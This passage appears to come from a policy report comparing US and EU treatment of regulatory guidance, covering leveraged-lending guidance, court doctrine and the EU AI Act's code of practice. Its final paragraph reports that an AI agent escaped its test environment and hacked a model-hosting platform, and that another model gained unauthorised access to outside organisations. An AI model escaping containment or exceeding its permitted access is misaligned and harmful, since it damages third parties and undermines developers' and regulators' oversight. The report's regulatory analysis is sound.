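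In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the guidance was a rule under the Act, even though it accepted that the guidance did not determine the outcome of any examination. The Act's definition of a rule includes statements of future policy, whether or not they are binding. Agencies must send such statements to both houses of Congress and to GAO before they can take effect. GAO based its decision on the text and the legal arguments, and did not review how examiners had used the guidance in practice.

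The agencies had now argued in writing that the guidance wasn't binding, which made it harder for them to insist on compliance. In 2018 they issued a clarification about the status of supervisory statements, though LSTA thought it might have added to the confusion. They later made rules on the limited role of guidance in supervision. How far the pressure on banks eased is disputed. According to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), members of the House Financial Services Committee complained in November 2025 that examiners had kept enforcing the guidance despite GAO's finding and the rules.

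On 5 December 2025, the OCC and FDIC (2025) rescinded both the guidance and the FAQ. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025) reports that the agencies called the documents "overly restrictive" and said they had contributed to banks' loss of market share to lenders outside regulatory oversight. The claim about market share fits the New York economists' findings. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the agencies also objected that the guidance had covered loans it was never meant to, such as those to financially strong companies, and that it had never been properly submitted to Congress. They replaced it with eight general principles. The two agencies' examiners still assess how banks make and rate leveraged loans, but they no longer use the 2013 guidance to do so.

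The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal, so a national bank and its parent company could have supervisors with different positions on the same guidance.

The 2013 guidance lasted more than twelve years, about as long as the 2001 version before it. Procedure cannot explain why it lasted so long, since two agencies were able to withdraw it with a joint statement. Its wording did not change in that time, but banks that could largely disregard it in 2013 could not safely do so by the end of 2014. A replacement may take longer to produce, because the OCC and FDIC said they would put any further guidance through notice and comment, according to Reg Report's *Agencies rescind 12-years-old guidance on leveraged lending* (2025).

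The two agencies have also restricted the tools that made the guidance effective. According to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026), in August 2026 they told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back supervisors can look. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the change as curbing supervisory warnings and moving away from criticism over process and documentation. Much of what examiners told banks in 2014 concerned process and documentation, including missing records of stress tests and of steps to improve weak loans.

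### Limits of the comparison with AI

Banks are unusually exposed to this kind of pressure. They need a charter to operate and deposit insurance to compete, and the government can take away both. Frontier AI developers in the United States have no equivalent licence to lose and no resident examiners reading their internal files. Bank examiners could also compare hundreds of similar loans using a ratio that lenders already understood. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, and experts still disagree about how to measure their risks.

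AI development might also move to other firms less easily than lending did. An investment fund with enough money can make a loan that a bank turns down, but a company that wants to replace a leading AI developer also needs scarce chips and specialist staff, though developers in another country may already have both.

When no official checks whether developers follow AI guidance, it most resembles the bank guidance in its first months, before the letters went out. Even then, the largest banks had examiners on site, and many of those banks still made loans that the guidance discouraged.

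## How American and European courts treat guidance

The dispute over the leveraged lending guidance went to Congress's audit office rather than to a judge. When a company takes guidance to court in the United States, judges may have to decide whether the agency should have issued it as a legislative rule, whether the company can challenge it before the agency enforces it, and how much weight the agency's reading of the law deserves. A company can win on one of these questions and still lose the case. European courts face similar questions but answer some of them differently, particularly whether an authority must follow its own guidelines.

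### Guidance that should have been a rule

A court can set aside US agency guidance that imposes new obligations without notice and comment, even if the policy is sensible and within the agency's powers. It is hard to tell when guidance imposes obligations, because agencies nearly always say that it is not binding.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided many of the leading cases. *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) concerned the FDA's limit for corn of 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. The FDA argued that the figure only indicated when it might take a producer to court. But it had written the limit in mandatory terms and expected producers to obtain an exception before exceeding it. The judges held that the FDA had bound itself and should have used notice and comment.

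In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the same court considered how officials used a guidance document as well as how they had worded it. In the document, the EPA told state permit offices to require more monitoring of air pollution, but added a final paragraph denying that the guidance created any obligations. The judges gave that paragraph no weight. EPA staff treated the document as settled policy, and companies had reason to believe they would not get valid permits without following it.

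On that reasoning, much of the guidance Parrillo studied would be unlawful, since companies that need an agency's approval seldom feel free to ignore its guidance. The D.C. Circuit later took a narrower view in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014). It accepted that coal companies might feel pressure to follow EPA guidance on mining permits, but rejected their challenge because the guidance had no legal effect.

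The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit took a similar approach in *Apple Inc. v. Squires* (2026). The patent office's director had told its internal board to weigh six factors when deciding whether to re-examine a patent that was already the subject of a lawsuit. Apple, Google, Cisco and Intel objected to these instructions, complaining that the board was turning down too many requests. The judges held that the instructions were a policy statement because they bound only the board. The director could always overrule the board, although directors generally had not. Congress had also given nobody a right to these reviews and had shielded most refusals from court review. The ruling may therefore not help an agency that issues similar instructions about a licence that qualified companies are entitled to.

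Under the approach in *Apple*, an agency can use guidance to bind its front-line staff if the person at the top remains free to decide otherwise. Courts had been divided on this point, and some judges had held that guidance must leave even front-line staff free to depart from it. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (2022), a study of the federal workplace-safety, immigration and equal-employment agencies, found that officials at all three thought guidance had to bind front-line staff if the agency was to treat people consistently. Parrillo found that companies seldom appeal to superiors, so guidance can pass the test in *Apple* and still leave them little practical choice.

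Agencies still lose such cases. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out FDA decisions refusing to let several companies sell flavoured e-cigarettes. According to LAW.co's case summary, *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026), the FDA had required applicants to show that flavoured products benefited adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. The judges held that this requirement was a substantive rule, which the FDA had adopted while deciding individual applications instead of through notice and comment.

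In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (April 2025), the Supreme Court rejected e-cigarette makers' argument that the FDA had departed from its own guidance about the evidence they needed. The Court found the FDA's decisions sufficiently consistent with that guidance, in which the agency had avoided firm commitments. Agencies therefore have a legal reason to keep guidance vague, although vague guidance is less useful to a company planning its tests.

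In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency can revise an interpretive rule without notice and comment, because it could issue the rule without them. The Labor Department had advised in 2006 that mortgage loan officers were generally not entitled to overtime pay, then took the opposite view in 2010. The ruling lets agencies keep guidance up to date, but the lenders faced a larger wage bill without having had a chance to comment.

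### Challenging guidance before enforcement

A company that disagrees with guidance would usually prefer a court ruling before it risks a penalty. But the Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to review only "final" agency action (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The test for finality comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a wildlife agency's opinion on how a water project would affect endangered fish. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The opinion was final even though a different agency ran the project and could technically disregard it, because ignoring the opinion would have exposed that agency's staff to serious penalties. The Congressional Research Service says *Bennett* effectively replaced an earlier test based on an action's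 immediate effect on a company's daily business.

General guidance often fails the *Bennett* test because it leaves everyone's legal position unchanged. The result may differ when an agency applies its view to a particular product, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held in *Brake Plus NWA, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2026). Two distributors sold a device that makes a car's upper brake light pulse four times before it stays on. A federal regulation requires brake lights to be "steady burning" but does not define the phrase. After investigating for more than four years, the road-safety agency NHTSA wrote to both distributors in July 2023 that the device put cars in breach of the regulation. NHTSA also planned to warn the dealers who bought it. A dealer could then face a penalty of up to $27,874 for each installation.

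The trial judge dismissed the distributors' suit because the letters were not final action. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed, reasoning that NHTSA had reached a legal conclusion about specific products and that its warnings would have a "powerful coercive effect" on dealers. Judge Kobes dissented, pointing out that the distributors could still sell the device. Any loss of customers would come from letters NHTSA had not yet sent, and he considered that loss a practical rather than a legal consequence.

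The majority came close to treating commercial pressure as a legal consequence, but only where an agency had singled out a product. The decision gives less help to companies covered only by a general guideline, and whether they can challenge it can depend on where they sue. Emily Parsons argues in a law-journal comment that the D.C. and Ninth Circuits disagree on when guidance is final. She proposes that courts review any guidance with a substantial impact on the people it affects. That would open much of the FDA's guidance to challenge and might lead agencies to publish less guidance.

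Even a successful challenge can take too long to be useful. The brake-light distributors sued in October 2023, and by May 2026 had won only the right to continue their case. Apple and the other technology companies sued in 2020 and lost in 2026. By then the patent office had withdrawn one of its instructions, and the director had taken over the decisions from the board. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

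### How much weight an agency's reading gets

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a meat-packing plant sought overtime pay for the nights they spent waiting on the premises in case of fire. The official who administered the wage law had published his views on waiting time. The Supreme Court held that courts may use such views as guidance but are not bound by them. Legal Planet's *After Loper, It's Skidmore All the Way* (2024) quotes the factors that determine how much weight a view gets: how thoroughly the official considered the question, how sound the reasoning is, whether the view is consistent with earlier and later statements, and anything else that makes it persuasive.

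Forty years later, in *Chevron*, the Court required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if they would have read it differently. But guidance rarely received this deference after *United States v. Mead* (2001), a case about the import duty on day planners. The Court reserved *Chevron* for cases in which Congress had given an agency power to act with the force of law and the agency had used that power. Customs offices were issuing more than 10,000 letters a year on such duties. These letters did not qualify, so they received only *Skidmore* weight.

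The U.S. Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now adopt the best reading of a statute rather than accept an agency's reading because it is permissible. The Court kept *Skidmore* and left in place earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. Courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. When Congress gives an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set appropriate testing standards, judges decide how far that discretion extends and whether the agency used it reasonably.

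The end of *Chevron* deference has little direct effect on guidance, because most guidance had already lost any claim to that deference in 2001. The indirect effects may be larger. An agency used to gain deference for its reading of a statute if it put that reading into a legislative rule. Without that advantage, an agency has less reason to spend years on notice and comment when it only wants to explain a statute, though it still needs a legislative rule to create a new duty.

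*Skidmore* has also become more important. *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law* (Jacobi and Mickel, 2025) argues that the framework, which lawyers had long treated as secondary, is now central to how courts review agencies' readings of statutes. By contrast, *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) describes a Supreme Court that emphasised independent review and traditional methods of reading statutes in the term after *Loper Bright*. The two positions are compatible, since a judge can take an agency's reasoning seriously and still reject its conclusion.

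In *Loper Bright*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that judges had traditionally given the most respect to readings that an agency adopted soon after the statute passed and then kept. If an agency revises its AI guidance every year as testing methods improve, courts may give the latest version less weight than they would give a version that had never changed. The agency can reduce this problem by explaining what new evidence led to the change, because the Court also accepted that an agency's view may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

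A company can get independent review of an agency's position even if it didn't challenge that position when it was issued. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about unwanted advertising faxes, the Federal Communications Commission had issued an order interpreting the statute, and federal law allowed only a short period for challenging such orders in an appeals court. The Supreme Court held that a trial judge in a later suit must still decide independently what the statute means, unless Congress has clearly ruled that out.

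Judges may still have to accept an agency's reading when guidance explains the agency's own regulation, but the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). A judge must first examine the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose and find that it is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect considered judgment rather than an argument invented for the lawsuit. A carefully reasoned bulletin from the agency's head might meet this test, but a staff member's email probably would not.

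*Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, but a pending case could weaken it. *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the justices agreed to hear *Beaird v. United States*, on whether judges must still follow the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines. The federal government argues that the commentary often still deserves deference, subject to *Kisor* (United States, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked the Court to go much further and end deference to agencies' readings of their own regulations (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Beaird v. United States*, 2026). If the Court agreed, guidance on regulations would carry weight only as far as it persuaded judges, as is already true of guidance on statutes.

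### The constitutional limit on official threats

Officials can also pressure a company without guidance or formal proceedings, by threatening it with consequences elsewhere. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits some of these threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to punish anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution and gave the police copies of its lists. One distributor withdrew the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, even though distributors were legally free to ignore the lists.

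The Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator in *NRA v. Vullo*. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's superintendent of financial services, published guidance letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of dealing with gun groups. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she had also privately offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with such groups. In May 2024 all nine justices found that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explains, Vullo could criticise the NRA but could not threaten companies she regulated in order to suppress its advocacy.

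The NRA gained little in practice. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The principle also applies only where officials are trying to punish or suppress speech. Most AI safety guidance is about testing models, protecting them from theft or reporting incidents, so an official who threatened to investigate a developer for skipping safety tests would not usually be targeting its opinions.

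A 2026 dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the limit. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days in February to agree. He warned that otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic still refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

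In August the court held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. It also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, and that the designation exceeded Hegseth's statutory powers. But a month later the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made on a different legal basis. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security functions. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that the ruling supported restrictions on defence contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work.

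Both decisions leave the government free to buy from another supplier, so the First Amendment protected Anthropic from the broadest punishments but not from losing its defence business.

### Soft law in the European courts

The EU treaties state that recommendations have no binding force, but the EU's Court of Justice has given them some legal effect. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a man who had worked in Belgium sought compensation for a hand condition missing from the Belgian list of occupational diseases. He relied on European Commission recommendations for a common European list. The Court held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national judges must consider them, especially when they help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU law. Judges may still reject a recommendation.

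Guidelines can constrain the authority that wrote them. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the European Court of Justice considered the European Commission's published guidelines on calculating fines. The Court held that the guidelines were not strictly rules of law, but that the Commission had limited its own discretion by publishing them. The Commission could not depart from them in an individual case without giving reasons consistent with equal treatment.

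This is nearly the reverse of the American approach. A US court may strike down a policy statement for lack of notice and comment if the agency treats it as binding on itself, whereas an EU court may annul a Commission decision that departs from the Commission's guidelines without a good reason. European companies can therefore rely on guidelines more safely, though not indefinitely. The pipe makers also complained that the Commission had applied the new guidelines to conduct from before it published them. The Court disagreed because the companies should have foreseen that the Commission might raise its fines.

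Soft law is hard to challenge directly in the EU courts. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), Belgium asked the Court to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling. The Court refused to consider the request because the recommendation had no binding legal effects. But it confirmed that a national court could ask it whether a recommendation was valid.

French banks used that indirect route in *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The European Banking Authority (EBA) had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to consumers, and the French regulator had announced that it would comply with them. The banking federation challenged the announcement in France's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. EU law required regulators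 and banks to "make every effort" to comply with such guidelines, but regulators could decline if they gave reasons. The court concluded that the EBA could only persuade, so its guidelines were not binding and the federation could not have asked the EU courts directly to annul them.

The Court nevertheless reviewed the guidelines strictly, because otherwise the EBA could have used non-binding texts to exceed the powers lawmakers had given it. It upheld the guidelines, and a commentary from the Oxford Faculty of Law (2022) criticises it for relying on the EBA's general aims and disregarding the wording of individual provisions. The indirect route also depends on a national court's willingness to refer a case. The federation later challenged other EBA guidelines in the same French court, but *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review* (Quelhas) reports that the court did not refer that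 case to Luxembourg.

Harmonised standards, the official European standards that companies can use to show compliance with EU law, have a stronger status. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued a supplier over crushed rock that had swelled and damaged a building. Their contract referred to a harmonised standard written by a private organisation. The Court held that the standard was part of EU law, and that the Court could therefore interpret it, because the Commission had requested the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's official journal. The Court has not given the same status to a code of practice under Articles 53 and 56 of the AI Act, covered in the next section. A harmonised standard is also slower to update, because a new version does not have the same legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it.

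### A developer ignores a guideline

Suppose a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover releases a powerful model that only its own staff have tested. The law requires adequate testing for serious risks, and under the regulator's guideline, adequate testing includes tests by outside experts. The regulator fines the developer. In Europe the law would be the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness. The United States has no equivalent federal statute, so the American version of the example assumes one with similar wording.

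A developer that sues as soon as a guideline appears will probably fail in both EU and American courts. The EU courts will not annul a guideline that has no binding effects. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will use them to guide enforcement. The French banks could challenge their national regulator's announcement, but the Commission enforces these AI duties itself, so the developer may have no national decision to contest. An American court would probably find that a general guideline is not final agency action. But if the agency wrote that the developer's model broke the law, the developer could rely on the brake-light case.

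Once an investigation begins, the developer should show that its own tests were as good as outside ones. The Commission must consider whether the developer's tests met the AI Act's requirement, since the guideline is only its interpretation of the Act. If it has accepted internal tests from a competitor in a similar position, it must explain why it is treating this developer differently. If an American agency refused to look at the developer's evidence, that refusal would strengthen the argument that its guideline was an unlawful legislative rule. If the developer won on that ground, the court would cancel the penalty, but the agency might be able to bring a new case directly under the statute.

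Whether the developer broke the law depends on what "adequate testing" means, not on the guideline alone. EU judges would interpret the AI Act themselves and could consider the guideline helpful, but they would not have to follow it. The developer could also ask them to disregard the guideline as unlawful. American judges would look for the best reading of the statute and give the guideline *Skidmore* weight, which depends on how persuasive it is. It would therefore carry more weight if the regulator had published evidence that internal testers miss serious faults than if it had merely asserted this. If the statute required whatever tests the regulator considered adequate, American judges would defer more to the regulator's choice.

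American and European courts differ most in how they review the size of a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose the maximum is €300 million and the Commission imposes €100 million. The EU Court has full jurisdiction over fines under the AI Act, so it can cancel the fine, cut it to €40 million or raise it to €150 million. It can use its own judgment even if the Commission followed its own guidelines. An American court reviewing an agency's penalty would normally ask whether the amount was lawful and reasonably explained, and would send it back to the agency if it was not.

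Under Article 101, the Commission must also consider commitments a company has made under a code of practice when it sets a fine. A voluntary text can therefore affect the size of the fine without determining whether the company broke the law.

No reported judgment has yet applied this fining power, but a pending case shows how a company might challenge a fine. EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026) records that in February 2026 X.AI Holdings asked the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision or, failing that, all or part of the fines. The decision predates the Commission's powers to fine general-purpose AI providers, so it must rest on another law.

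### Does weaker deference free companies from guidance?

The earlier estimate of the cost of departing from guidance suggests that some companies would still follow guidance they think is wrong even if judges no longer defer to agencies. In that example, the expected cost was $4 million. If weaker deference halved the company's 30% chance of losing, the expected cost would fall to $2.5 million. A company that would have to spend $3 million to follow the guidance might then ignore it. One that could comply for $500,000 would still do so even if it were certain to win, because a 50% chance of having to fight a $2 million case costs $1 million on average.

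This calculation also leaves out companies waiting for an agency's approval. A favourable precedent does little for them if they would have to spend years in court to use it.

Parrillo's interviews are better evidence than the arithmetic. He conducted them long after *Mead* had limited most guidance on statutes to *Skidmore* weight, yet many companies still felt they had to follow it, and hardly any interviewees attributed this to judicial deference. The comparison is imperfect because guidance on an agency's own regulations received stronger deference before *Kisor*. But if deference had been the main source of pressure, companies should have cared much more about whether guidance interpreted a statute or a regulation.

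Weaker deference could still help companies that never sue, because an agency that expects to lose in court may bring fewer cases or accept smaller settlements. Trade associations can also spread the cost of a lawsuit across an industry, as the French banks did.

The largest AI developers can afford to litigate, so they are harder to intimidate than a small manufacturer. Google joined a six-year legal fight over patent reviews, and Anthropic sued when the government threatened much of its business. But both companies had a great deal at stake. A developer that disagrees with a guideline recommending six weeks of outside testing has much less reason to sue, especially if it hopes to sell its models to the agency that wrote the guideline.

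## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice describes in detail how they can meet those duties. Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. A company that declines to sign has the same duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Independent experts wrote the code. The chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and took written comments on it until 30 March. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

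### How the code relates to the AI Act

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. The Act identifies these models mainly by the computing power used to train them (see the next section). Their providers must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

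Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a company has three ways to show that it complies. It can rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, follow that standard once it exists, or satisfy the Commission that it has used "alternative adequate means".

Signing the code does not give a developer the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard, although people often assume it does. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union wrote in the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended parts of the Act, that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

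Suppose a company spends two weeks testing whether its model can hack into computer networks, and the Commission considers two weeks too short. If a harmonised standard called for two weeks, the Commission would have to presume that the company had complied unless it could prove otherwise. If only the code called for two weeks, the Commission would not have to overcome that presumption, but the company could still use the code as evidence, and the Commission would find it awkward to reject a method from a code it had publicly judged adequate. Signing the code proves little by itself, because the company must show that it did what the code describes.

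Article 56 governs the code. The Commission must assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, publish its assessment and keep monitoring how well the code works. Until July 2026 the Commission could also give the code "general validity" across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of national representatives votes. artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the older text, which includes this power. The Omnibus removed the power because lawmakers reasoned that a code with such limited legal effect did not need formal approval. This removed one way the code could have become law, and a revised code will not have to go through the committee.

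According to the text reproduced in *Article 56*, the Commission may set binding common rules of its own if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Developers therefore have a reason to help keep the code adequate, as the American video-game industry had with its ratings board.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaching the Act, but not for breaking the code alone. The article does not specify whether a company's code commitments should raise or lower the fine. A company that kept most of its commitments could reasonably ask for a reduction, while one that knowingly skipped a test it had promised to run would struggle to argue that the breach was unintentional.

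### What signatories promise

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory to the first two chapters fills in a standard form about each model, provides the necessary documentation within 14 days to companies that build on the model, and respects websites' machine-readable instructions not to use their content for training.

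The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Each signatory writes two main documents. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which covers the whole company and explains how it assesses risks, which risks it will accept and who is responsible. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before launch. The second is a Model Report, which the company submits for each model before release. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions, while the public may see only a summary.

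To assess a model, a signatory first lists the ways the model could cause serious harm and writes scenarios for each. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including versions with few safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available. It promises not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and handle sensitive findings responsibly.

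A signatory continues to assess a model after release. It monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents to regulators, within two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure such as a power grid. It reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner after a serious incident or a near miss, and must explain what changed and why in each update.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

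The code leaves much of this work to the company. Under Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter, a signatory must divide each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. Under Measure 1.1, it must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, and state its assumptions.

A company might define three tiers of cyberattack capability. A model in the lowest tier can find well-known flaws in old software. One in the middle tier can help a skilled attacker work faster, and one in the top tier can break into a well-defended network alone. Suppose the company's current model is in the middle tier, and the company decides that a model reaches the top tier when it succeeds in 60% of a set of practice break-ins. Its next model succeeds in 48%.

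Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin, so the company cannot simply conclude that the new model is below the boundary. The margin allows for abilities that testers missed, abilities that appear after the assessment, and users who get round the safeguards. If the company thinks that better tools and instructions could add 15 percentage points, it should plan for 63% and treat the model as top-tier. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it can make the risk acceptable, for instance by restricting who can use the model, adding safeguards and assessing it again.

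But the company chose the tiers, the 60% boundary and the 15-point margin. A less cautious developer could set the boundary at 90% and release the same model. It would have to justify that figure to the AI Office, so the measure constrains developers only as far as officials can recognise a poor justification and are willing to object. In November 2026 three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they warned that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations and called for the EU to build the capacity to check them.

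Some company frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause that lets the developer go ahead with a riskier model if a competitor has already released a similar one. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little danger when another is already available. But if every developer relied on such a clause, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

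### Signing, signing one chapter and refusing

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, is on the list.

The European Commission will focus its oversight of signatories on whether they are following the code. It has also promised to trust them more, because they are open about the measures they take. If a signatory had not yet carried out every measure in the code's early months, the Commission promised that the AI Office would assume good faith and help it catch up. Signing is attractive in practice because the company and its regulator work from the same list of measures.

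xAI is in that position for safety but not for the other two subjects. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the chapter's help in demonstrating compliance, so xAI must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. A partial signature lets a company accept the part of the code it finds tolerable, though the Commission describes opting out only by chapter. It has not offered signatories the chance to drop a single awkward measure, such as free access for evaluators.

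Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports. The objection has some basis, since the Act has no provision as specific as the code's commitment not to retaliate against outside evaluators. But Article 55 of the Act is so general that any usable explanation of it has to add detail, and Meta can still comply in another way.

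The Commission's plans for supervising companies that don't sign the code make the freedom not to sign less useful. These companies have to report the measures they have taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a "gap analysis" that compares the measures with the code, so a company that rejected the code may still have to account for each difference from it. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

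These are demands on time and staff rather than penalties for refusing, and a company as large as Meta can meet them. They resemble the pressures that Parrillo found in American regulation, where companies followed guidance partly to earn an inspector's goodwill. A small developer without a compliance department has a stronger reason to sign, because comparing its own methods with the code might take more work than adopting the code's methods. Refusing also has one advantage for Meta, since it can't be accused of breaking commitments in a code it didn't sign.

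### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission still describes these talks as its first tool of choice and intends to use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

Those powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the EU. It can also fine a company for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering a measure, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which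 the Commission can then make binding. A company that offers a new safeguard in these talks may therefore become legally bound to do something that neither the Act nor the code spelled out.

Some older models remain outside these powers for now, but they include few of the most capable ones. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication.

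Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He had found the Office very cooperative until then. He takes the requests to mean that it now expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The second option again makes the code the measure of compliance for companies that did not sign.

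Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Officials also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. Cooperation therefore spared some companies a formal request, at least in the first round.

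OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the full code, but the AI Office still sent them formal requests. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, and it sent the formal requests after judging the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report.

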